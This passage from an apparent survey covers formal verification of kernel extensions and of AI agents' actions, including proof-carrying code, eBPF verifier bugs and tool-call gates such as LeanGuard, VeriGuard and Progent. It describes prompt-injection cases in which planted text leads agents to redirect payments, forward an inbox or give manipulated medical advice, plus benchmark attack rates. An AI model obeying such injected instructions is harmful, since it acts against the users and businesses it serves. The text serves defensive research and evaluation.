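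Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select the network packets an application needs. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods. Producing a proof took thousands of times as long. Lee (1996) reported 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help. When it couldn't complete a proof, the programmer had to add new facts about arithmetic, which the prover saved for later sessions.

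The kernel doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the program or its proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The policy defines what "safe" means. For these filters it covered only memory access, so a filter that picks out the wrong packets would pass. A stricter policy could require a program to acquire a lock before writing and, through a postcondition, to release it before finishing.

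The kernel must also reject safe programs whose suppliers haven't found a proof. The supplier can add a run-time check before any memory access that is hard to prove safe, which makes the proof easier but slows the program.

### Ranges in place of single values

Linux admits code in a similar way, but the kernel finds the safety argument itself. Users can load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF to handle network traffic or monitor the machine, and a component called the verifier checks each program first. The verifier has to be fast and run without human help, so it uses abstract interpretation, tracking sets of possible values through the program instead of single ones.

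*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives small examples of how the verifier tracks the values a register can hold. If a register holds a value from 2 to 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. If the range is 5 to 15 and the program branches on whether the value exceeds 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on one branch and 5 to 10 on the other. The analysis is sound as long as the tracked set includes every value that can occur, even if it also includes some that can't. The verifier keeps four such ranges for each register (signed and unsigned, at 32 and 64 bits) and also records which bits are known. If the known bits give a number the binary form 01x0, with x unknown, the number must be 4 or 6, so a range of 2 to 6 shrinks to 4 to 6.

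The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* shows how the verifier checks memory access before a program runs. A program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet must first compare the packet's start plus 14 with the packet's end, and exit if the packet is too short. On the remaining path, the verifier records that at least 14 bytes are readable, so it accepts the read. Without the comparison, it would reject the program even if every packet on that network were long enough. To save work, the verifier stops checking a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers.

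A program that passes should access only memory it is allowed to use, treat each value according to its type, and terminate. It may still not do anything sensible. For example, a program that discards all network traffic can pass.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has a buffer of 800 bytes. It first writes $u$ bytes, where $u$ is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most $800 - u$ more, starting at position $u$. The second write can't go past $u + (800 - u) = 800$. But the verifier tracks the starting position and the length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, and computes

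$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600].$$

The verifier concludes that the program might write far beyond the buffer. This is a false alarm, as basic algebra would show. Rice's theorem guarantees that any sound, automatic checker has some false alarms, but it doesn't explain this one. The verifier's designers chose to track ranges because they take little computation, but ranges don't record relations between registers. Other analyses do record them, but would take longer and add a great deal of code to the kernel.

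Programmers then have to rewrite code that was already correct, often with little guidance. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the error message marks where verification stopped, which can be far from where the program lost a fact the verifier needed for its proof. *Rex*, a framework from 2025, removes the mismatch by having developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust. It leaves termination and stack safety to a small run-time layer because they are unsuited to static analysis. Cai and colleagues object that safe languages enlarge the trusted base, since the kernel must rely on the language's implementation.

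### When the checker has bugs

When a program must be proved safe before it runs, safety depends on the checker being correct. Anderson wanted a checking mechanism small enough to analyse completely, but the eBPF verifier more than doubled in size in four years, according to *SafeBPF* (2024). The paper also reported that the verifier had no formal specification and that researchers had verified only parts of it. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) called a comprehensive investigation of the verifier's soundness an open problem, made harder by the changes in every kernel release.

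Researchers have verified some parts of the verifier, including its range analysis, where earlier work had found bugs. A tool called Agni translates the kernel's C code for this analysis into logical formulas, which an SMT solver checks. Agni is now part of the verifier's routine tests, and it has shown that the arithmetic and branch operations are sound up to a 2026 version of Linux. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) gives a new routine for multiplying partly known numbers. The routine is formalized in a proof assistant, and Linux adopted it in version 6.18.

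Despite these proofs, the range analysis kept producing impossible ranges for more than three years. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace the problem to branches that can never run. Suppose a register must hold 15, and the bit record gives this exact value while the range record gives only 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining this with the bit record raised the lower bound to 15, which produced a range from 15 to 10. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" instead of marking the branch as dead, and went on analysing code that could never run. That code can easily look unsafe when the register might hold anything.

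Agni had proved that no real value escapes the tracked set. A dead branch has no real values, so the theorem holds trivially there, whatever the verifier does. The errors made the verifier reject safe programs but did not let unsafe ones through. In one incident, it rejected valid programs from the networking software Cilium when machines restarted, and an entire cluster of servers lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a test that detects contradictory records and immediately drops the branch, with an average overhead of 1.48%. They verified its central routine with Lean and an SMT solver, and the test is now part of Linux.

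To handle lost relations such as $u + (800 - u)$, researchers have returned to proof-carrying code. In a set of kernel patches called BCF, the eBPF Certificate Framework, the verifier still tries its ranges first. If it can't establish a safety condition $C$ on a path with path condition $P$, it sends the formula $P \wedge \neg C$, which describes a run that takes the path and breaks the condition, to an SMT solver outside the kernel. The solver proves that the formula can't be true, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. This method and a closely related one have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

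BCF's proof checker has about five thousand lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One rule for simplifying comparisons between products did not account for products wrapping around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, $64 \times 2$ is $-128$, so the rule let the checker accept a false equation. One false equation is enough to refute anything, so Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that "proves" any safety condition. They also showed that a kernel with BCF's patches accepts forged certificates. The checker accepted two other kinds of proof step without checking them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in the programs that BCF's developers used for their evaluation. Cai and colleagues found the wrap-around bug when they tried and failed to prove the rule correct.

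Their replacement, Keel, has a computer-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can't be true. The proof also covers memory errors in the C code and limits on time and memory. On 1,588 program files from real projects, Keel and BCF's checker reached the same verdicts, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust the verifier code that writes the formula, the C compiler and the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls.

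### Types that follow the data

While the eBPF verifier tracks which values a register can hold, a type system for information flow tracks which inputs could have influenced those values, so it can prove noninterference for all runs. Each variable's type is a set of inputs. After `x := y + z`, the type of `x` contains every input in the types of `y` and `z`. If the assignment is inside a branch, the type also includes the inputs that the branch condition depends on, because the new value may reveal which branch the program took. At each output, the checker verifies that the type contains only inputs the recipient is allowed to learn about.

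Unlike self-composition, such a type system does not need a second copy of the program, but it is less precise. For example, self-composition proves that `if h = 0 then l := l + 1 else l := 1 + l` is harmless, since both branches add 1 to `l`, but the type system raises a false alarm because the assignments are under a condition on `h`.

van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015), in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, derive a program's dependencies before anyone has chosen a policy. The same analysis can then serve for many policies, including ones that change during a run. They give the example of an employer who lets someone in the personnel department see sensitive data in order to answer a regulator, and later withdraws the permission. Timing the withdrawal is delicate. Suppose a program sends $x$ to the employee, and then, only if $x$ is positive, sends 1 and withdraws the permission.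 In either case it goes on to send 2 and 3. The third message is 2 if $x$ was positive and 3 if it wasn't. So in the runs where the program withdraws the permission, the employee learns something about $x$ from a message sent afterwards. The guarantee ignores what an observer can infer from timing or from how far the program has got.

### Checking an agent's workflow graph

Developers sometimes plan an AI agent's work in advance as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges are the permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from agents built with four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it before deployment.

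In one of Agentproof's example workflows, an agent sorts incoming email and drafts replies. A developer has added a drafting step for normal-priority messages but forgotten to connect it to the step that sends them. Replies to these messages would never be sent, and no error would appear. A gate that checks each action wouldn't catch this, because the agent never requests a forbidden action. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

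Other structural checks detect exits that no path reaches and loops that no path leaves. One optional check determines whether a person always approves before the agent uses a sensitive tool. It deletes every human step from the graph and searches for a path from the start to the tool. If one exists, the agent can reach the tool without human approval.

Agentproof translates each rule about order, such as "after fetching personal data, anonymize it within three steps", into a finite automaton much like Schneider's. It then searches over pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. If the graph has $|V|$ nodes and the automaton has $|Q|$ states, there are at most $|V| \cdot |Q|$ pairs, so the search ends even though loops allow infinitely many paths.

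Rules of the form "a review must eventually follow a draft" become weaker in this translation, because no finite path can violate them. As Xavier and colleagues define it, the automaton reports a violation only if a second draft comes before any review, so a workflow that drafts once and ends without a review passes.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and deliberately seeded with typical mistakes. Five (27%) had structural defects, and ten (55%) failed a rule that required human approval. Because the mistakes were deliberate, these figures show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The approval rule was also weak, because it only required a human step somewhere in the graph. A workflow in which a person reviews a payment after it has been sent would pass.

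The checks are probably fast enough for workflows of present size. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. The checks for ordering rules were tested at a much smaller scale, on the 18 workflows, where the search never covered more than 24 pairs.

The proof applies to the agent only if the extracted graph matches it. In LangGraph, the extractor recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names. An approval step with another name causes a false alarm, and a model step called `humanize_text` would presumably count as an approval. Some frameworks also let an agent add steps while it runs, and the proof then no longer applies until someone checks the new graph. Agentproof assumes the agent might take any edge, which keeps the analysis sound but raises false alarms about paths that the routing conditions rule out. Xavier and colleagues did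 not measure how many false alarms this causes.

### Agents that leave nothing to extract

All these methods start from a finite object fixed in advance, whether machine code, a program text or a graph. The object may generate infinitely many runs, but the proof goes through the object itself.

An agent that chooses each action as it goes has no workflow written in advance to check. A developer can still draw it as a graph, with one node for the model and edges to and from every tool. Since the model may choose any tool at each step, every sequence of tool calls is a path through the graph. A rule such as "no send after reading a file" therefore fails if the agent has both tools, regardless of how likely the agent is to break it. The rules that pass are mostly those that hold whatever the agent does, such as "never delete a table" for an agent that has no tool for deleting tables. Dantas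 and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees for an agent's plan as a whole.

A developer can still verify the gate's policy, because the policy is finite even when the agent's behaviour isn't. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from a request in ordinary language. The model produces a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with preconditions and postconditions for that function. The system asks the user about ambiguities (or settles them itself if no user is available), then generates and runs tests. Next, it uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to try to prove the Hoare triple. If a test or proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function. Once the proof succeeds, the function screens each action the agent proposes.

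Miculicich and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned memory. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A language model judges each action | 0.0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0.0% | 63.3% |

With three other models, VeriGuard and the language-model judge also both stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. On a second benchmark, about access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On a third, about forbidden activities on websites, between 5% and 9% of its refusals blocked permitted actions.

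Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. The generated policy alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about half to 10%, and the next steps brought it to zero before they added the Nagini proof. The benchmark therefore can't measure the proof's contribution, which matters for inputs that the tests and attacks didn't include.

The proof also doesn't cover how the policy function gets its arguments, such as a list of recipients. A language model extracts them from the agent's text at run time. VeriGuard's prompt contains a sample extraction in which the text gives one recipient's address and only the name of another, but the answer presented as correct includes an address for both, so the second address is a guess. If such a guess is wrong, the verified function checks a different email from the one the agent will send.

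### Having the agent write a program first

The best way to give a verifier something to check in advance is to have the agent write a program for the whole task instead of calling tools one by one. The verifier checks the program before it runs. The program can contain branches for whatever it may find, and a proof covers all of them. Proof-carrying code suits this approach well because it was designed for code from untrusted suppliers. The agent can search for the proof by any method, and the host needs only a small checker.

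In the earlier example, an agent summarises customer feedback in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete the audit log. The agent's program, which is written before the agent reads any feedback, would fetch the feedback, ask a model for a summary and send the summary to the user. The proof holds for any text the model might return. Because the program contains no deletion and no second recipient, the hidden instruction can't make it delete the log or send the summary to anyone else. The instruction can still make the summary false, because proofs of this sort limit what a program can do with a model's judgement but don't verify the judgement itself.

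This approach depends on whether AI can write proofs about realistic programs, and Keel is good evidence that it can. Cai and colleagues chose the design and stated the theorems. Under their direction, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to write the proofs and the checker, including its C code. The proof that the C code matches its specification runs to 52,398 lines, and the proof about its use of time and memory adds another 12,863. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI tools. Adding 13 rules later took only 633 lines in total. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, also uses language models to search for proofs about systems software, where large proof scripts have so far taken a lot of manual work.

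Specialists in verification produced Keel's theorems, though, and an agent asked to tidy up a server has no such specialist to help it. If the agent also writes the specification, errors in the specification can undo the guarantee. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Surprises are the other difficulty. A program written in advance may meet a situation that none of its branches covers, and the agent then has to write a new one. Hoare's rule for sequences allows for this:

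$$\{P\}\, c_1\, \{Q\} \;\text{ and }\; \{Q\}\, c_2\, \{R\} \;\Rightarrow\; \{P\}\, c_1; c_2\, \{R\}$$

The agent can write and run $c_1$, look at the results, and then write $c_2$. If the gate requires a proof that $c_2$ is safe starting from $Q$, the safety guarantee covers the whole run, even though the whole program didn't exist at the start. $Q$ has to record everything the later proof will need, such as how much the agent has already spent. The proofs don't guarantee that the agent will finish the task, since it may never write $c_2$.

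Making these pieces shorter lets the agent react more freely to what it finds, but each proof then covers less. If an agent reconsiders after every step, each program it submits is a single tool call with known arguments, and proving the program safe means checking that call against a rule.

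## Checking one proposed action against written rules

A single tool call is easier to check than a program because its tool and arguments are already fixed. The gate that checks the call still has to find the other facts the rules depend on and ensure that the call it approved is the one that takes effect. Sankar and colleagues built a separate component for each of these jobs in LeanGuard, their gate for tool calls. They wrote both the policies and the code that applies them in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof.

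### One call through the gate

The paper's example is a shop's customer-service agent. A customer wants to exchange an item. One of the agent's tools returns a note from an attacker, who tells the agent to put the price difference on a certain gift card and says the customer has already approved. The agent follows the note and proposes the exchange without asking the customer.

Host software intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's system, and how it does so affects which calls it can catch. AEGIS, the gate that Yuan and colleagues built, patches the software libraries that an agent uses to communicate with its model. A developer can install it with two lines of code, but it misses any call that the agent's code makes without those libraries.

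The gate then checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names and types. Attackers can try to defeat this step by nesting a harmful command deeper in the data than a simple checker searches. AEGIS searches 32 layers and marks a call as suspicious if it cannot search all of it.

Next, the gate collects facts. In LeanGuard, an adapter, which is trusted code specific to this shop, takes a snapshot of the shop's database and determines who owns the order and whether it has arrived. The customer must approve the exchange on a separate confirmation screen that shows its exact details, and the note's claim of approval doesn't count as evidence. The confirmation can be used only once, only for those arguments, and only while the relevant part of the database stays the same.

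Suppose the customer has logged in, the order has arrived and the agent has looked up its status. The gate evaluates the shop's requirements as follows, first for the call that the attacker prompted and then for a corrected one:

| Requirement | Source of the evidence | First call | Corrected call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Database and login record | Met | Met |
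| The agent has read the order's status | Record of earlier actions | Met | Met |
| The order has arrived | Database | Met | Met |
| Nobody has exchanged this order before | Record of earlier actions | Met | Met |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | Database | Not met | Met |
| The customer has confirmed exactly this exchange | Confirmation record | Not met | Met |

LeanGuard denies the first call and lists the two requirements it failed. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms an exchange with a payment method from the account, and LeanGuard allows the new call.

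Before the tool runs, LeanGuard records that it is about to dispatch the call. It treats a single-use operation as used from the moment of dispatch, and an operation with an unknown outcome stays blocked. If a gate recorded only successes and the connection failed halfway through an exchange, the agent could try again and the customer might pay twice.

Finally, the gate records the outcome, along with the facts on which it based its decision. AEGIS protects its record against later changes by signing each entry and linking it to the one before. If $d_n$ is the content of entry $n$, its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is

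$$h_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(d_n \,\|\, h_{n-1}),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Anyone who edits an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the one built into the next entry. An auditor can therefore detect the edit. The chain can't reveal a call that never reached the gate.

### Why missing evidence must mean denial

LeanGuard's policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid rules an action out. For a policy $P$ and a context $c_t$ (the proposed call, the trusted facts and the history), let $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply. The gate's decision is

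$$D_P(c_t) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c_t) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c_t) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c_t) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{ErrorFree}_P(c_t).$$

The gate allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every requirement holds, and no forbid applies. Even a broad permit can't override a requirement or a forbid, so an administrator who adds either one can only make the gate stricter.

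The last term handles missing evidence. Suppose a rule forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, and the database doesn't respond. If a program treats the missing answer as "false", the forbid rule doesn't apply, $\neg f$ is true, and the gate allows the refund because the lookup failed. An "or" can cause the same problem, since one true alternative can hide a failure to evaluate the other. LeanGuard distinguishes false conditions from those it could not evaluate, and denies the call if any relevant condition failed to evaluate.

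This caution causes false alarms. On one benchmark, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, and another 835 were market orders to buy or sell shares, which didn't state a price for LeanGuard to check.

### What the soundness theorem says

The formula above is the intended decision, and the gate is a program that computes it, possibly with bugs. Sankar and colleagues therefore gave their policy language a separate mathematical meaning, based on a Lean library for temporal logic called LeanLTL. Write $[\![P]\!]$ for the set of contexts that satisfy the formula under this meaning. The soundness theorem states that for every policy $P$ and every context $c_t$,

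$$D_P(c_t) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; c_t \in [\![P]\!].$$

They also proved the converse, so the gate misses no violations of the formal policy and raises no false alarms relative to it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the gate is deciding about one known context. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

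The guarantee depends on accurate evidence, a gate that every consequential call must pass, and rules that express what the shop wants. For the experiments, an AI tool drafted the rules from policies in ordinary English, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They ended up with 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. The theorem would still hold if the researchers had missed a mistake in the rules.

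The consent check depends on an accurate confirmation record. The theorem guarantees that a matching, unused record exists, but not that the customer actually consented. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a wrong record, such as one that left out the customer's limit on the payment. The gate then applied its rules correctly, but to false information.

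### Tests with and without the gate

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Each model attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without the gate, with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and with one that also reported what was wrong.

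| Result on τ²-bench | No gate | Gate, bare denial | Gate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a language model found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The figure of 33 is a minimum because the researchers got it by replaying recorded conversations through the rules, and a replay can't establish whether a customer had consented. The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules control the gate and define what counts as forbidden. They confirm that no forbidden call got around the gate, but not that the rules are right. The last row is a more independent check because the language model judged the calls against the benchmark's original policy in English.

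The gate stopped 1,702 calls. The most common problem was missing authority, such as changing a booking without the customer's confirmation or acting on someone else's order. Almost as many calls were invalid, mostly because telecom agents tried to operate the customer's phone themselves.

With feedback, the overall drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but completion of the shop tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that two of the Lean rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy. Those two rules alone stopped 164 calls, which were presumably false alarms by the benchmark's standard.

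The other benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to prompt injection. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction is in the user's request, while in an indirect one it is in data the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues evaluated 2,611 cases in seven areas, including telecom, medicine and finance. They used a read-only setting, where the agent could look up the customer's records but had no authority to change anything.

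| Result on DTap | All areas, no gate | All areas, LeanGuard | Telecom, no gate | Telecom, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

A gate that refuses every change will block most attacks, but also much of the useful work. In travel, finance and legal work, the agents completed no harmless tasks. In medicine, the gate blocked even patient registration, which accounts for about half of the harmless tasks lost. Telecom is the fairest comparison because its harmless tasks rarely require changes, and there the protection did not reduce the number of harmless tasks completed. It remains unknown how many attacks LeanGuard would stop if the agents also had authority to make legitimate changes.

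The attacks that still succeeded show the limit of a gate on tool calls. In all 289, the harm was in the agent's reply, and LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. Agents misreported the amount of a bill, asked customers for card details under a false pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Among attacks that the benchmark judged only on the text of the reply, 41.0% succeeded without the gate and 30.2% with it. Three kinds of medical attack required a tool call, such as ordering an unnecessary test, and direct attacks of these kinds never succeeded with the gate.

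### Correcting a denied call

LeanGuard's feedback lists the failed rules and gives a plain-language hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. Agents that received it repeated themselves less, and the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Recovered actions, which the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48, still only 9.1% of the denied actions.

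Not every denial should lead to another action, though. Together, the two versions of the gate denied 1,613 actions under the policy. In 344 of these cases, the right response was to do nothing, because the action had already happened or the policy ruled it out. Another 534 required a different tool, 298 required an earlier step such as identifying the customer, and 185 required the customer's approval.

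The remaining 252 denials had wrong argument values, and for these LeanGuard can search for a correction without the model. Let $x_t$ be the proposed arguments, $C_t$ a finite set of candidate replacements, and $c_t(x')$ the same context with arguments $x'$. The search looks for an $x'$ such that

$$x' \in C_t \;\wedge\; \mathrm{EditOK}(x_t, x') \;\wedge\; D_P(c_t(x')) = \text{allow}.$$

EditOK is a human-written condition that specifies which changes preserve the user's intention. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40 instead and prove that the policy allows it.

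Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the 252 recorded denials. It found and proved a correction for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they would help. In 22 cases an agent later arrived at the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. The proof covers only whether the policy permits the new call. Whether the call matches what the customer wants depends on how well someone has written EditOK. For example, when an agent requested payment of a telecom bill that wasn't yet due, the search switched to another bill that was overdue. The policy permits this, but a customer who asked about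 the first bill may not expect it.

### Where the gate has to be

A correct rule can still fail because the software checks it in the wrong place. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) used 97 simulated banking tasks to compare two places for checking the rule that a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes anything.

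The first design divided the conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. Ordinary code chose the phase, and sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution with an unverified customer. The second design had no phases. It intercepted every call that would change something and, if verification hadn't yet succeeded, replaced the call with a request to verify.

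| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Gate on the phase of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the tool call | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate on the tool call, none of the 467 calls that would change something ran before the customer was verified. The gate on the phase made no difference, because the code inferred the phase from indirect signs and could get it wrong. If the agent proposed a change while the code had classified the conversation as general advice, nothing checked whether the customer had been verified.

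The percentages come from a single run with one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and 4.3% is only four tasks, so they are weak evidence about how often agents break the rule. The reason for the difference is more convincing. The rule concerns changes to the bank's data, and only the second design checks it at every change, a condition called complete mediation. The first design also restricted which tools the agent could use in each phase, which contributed to its low completion rate.

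Lim and colleagues also tried putting the procedure into the agent's instructions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which often skipped verification, this cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 15.6%. Unlike a gate, however, an instruction can't reliably bring the rate to zero.

### Two other rule languages

LeanGuard denies whatever its rules don't permit. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, chose the opposite default. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and a response:

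```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is not a verified family member (the exclamation mark means "not"). If that check is true, the agent must ask the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, have its model reconsider, or run a substitute action. If no rule's check is true, the action goes ahead.

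A rule language that permits any action no rule covers is easy to add to an existing agent, because a new rule affects only the situations it describes. But it also permits any dangerous action the rule's author didn't anticipate. An author can reverse the default for a single tool. For example, one AgentSpec rule checks whether a robot is about to pour liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule therefore applies to a laptop and to any object the author never thought of.

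Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs written by a coding agent and prevented a robot agent from carrying out any hazardous task. The robot's completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But they wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results show what the rule language can express but not how well the rules work against unforeseen risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a small set of examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in new cases. The rules o1 wrote for self-driving cars prevented violations of traffic law in five of eight scenarios.

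*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent asked to summarise emails has no reason to send any, but an agent asked to email Alice an update does. Progent's policies list which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more.

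Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes permissions for reading emails and posting on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack permission to messages sent to that name. However, one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which may lead the model to propose permission to send email.

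To catch this, Progent compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. For each tool, let $\Phi_P(v)$ be the formula that says $P$ allows a call with arguments $v$. An SMT solver checks whether

$$\forall v:\; \Phi_{P'}(v) \Rightarrow \Phi_P(v).$$

If this holds for every tool, the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, a person or a rule that someone set in advance must approve the change. The permission to send email would need approval, as would the earlier permissions to read emails and post on Slack. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow, whatever text the model has read.

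With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every policy expansion. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction came from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Careful approval should make Progent safer still and needn't be much work, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

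Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench, where it didn't help. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 2.0% without any gate, a difference that could be chance. They used LeanGuard's own rules to define "forbidden", which favours LeanGuard. Still, most violations that got past Progent concerned the order of events or the state of the database, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. Progent's rules test only a call's tool and arguments, so they can reflect such facts only if the model happens to write them into the policy.

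### Language models as judges

Rules in any of these languages need facts that code can extract. A gate that uses a language model as its judge can also consider what a request means. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, a judge using Google Cloud's semantic governance policies can reject the call even if nobody has written a rule about calendars. A judge might also recognise unreleased quarterly results paraphrased in an email to an investor, which a rule that looks for particular words would miss.

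Such judges can perform well, and the language-model judge in Miculicich and colleagues' tests stopped every attack. But a judge's approval isn't a certificate, even if the judge does well on a benchmark. A certificate needs a precise statement of what it certifies, and Google's system deliberately doesn't translate its rules into a formal language, so there is no such statement to prove a verdict against. The judge might also approve a call that it rejected earlier.

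The judge also relies on weaker evidence. Pogorelec reports that it decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. Google advises customers to put any fact a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. If nobody updates the date, the judge will apply the rule wrongly. The conversation may also contain an attacker's text, which LeanGuard would never accept as evidence but which might affect a language model's decision.

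In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, a language model reviewed calls that LeanGuard had already allowed and flagged 182 of them. It flagged 71 for doubtful customer consent, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record. Another 37 flags depended on information the model didn't have. For example, it flagged roaming activations because it didn't have the company records showing that the customer was abroad. But it also flagged 23 transfers to a human employee, which the Lean policy has no rule about, and a few of its consent flags were justified because the confirmation record was wrong.

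The two methods therefore make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them. If a call must pass both a proven gate and a judge, the judge can only add refusals, so the soundness theorem's guarantees still hold. The judge's errors are then either false alarms or missed violations of rules that the gate couldn't have checked. A limit on refund amounts, which Google gives as an example of a rule for the judge, takes only simple arithmetic to check and belongs in the proven gate. If the judge can also overrule the gate's denials, the guarantees no longer hold.

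## Proving facts about the rules, and whether the rules say what was meant

An administrator can analyse a gate's policy before the agent proposes anything, because the policy is a fixed text. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this kind of advance analysis to the software around an agent. It models the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, limited only to the types the software accepts, and requires a proof that the software enforces the policy for every such action. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training or intentions, so it would hold even if the model tried to break the rules.

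LeanGuard's soundness theorem guarantees that its gate applies any set of rules correctly, but it doesn't show what those rules allow in combination. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules that each look reasonable can together allow a request that nobody intended.

### From rules to a formula

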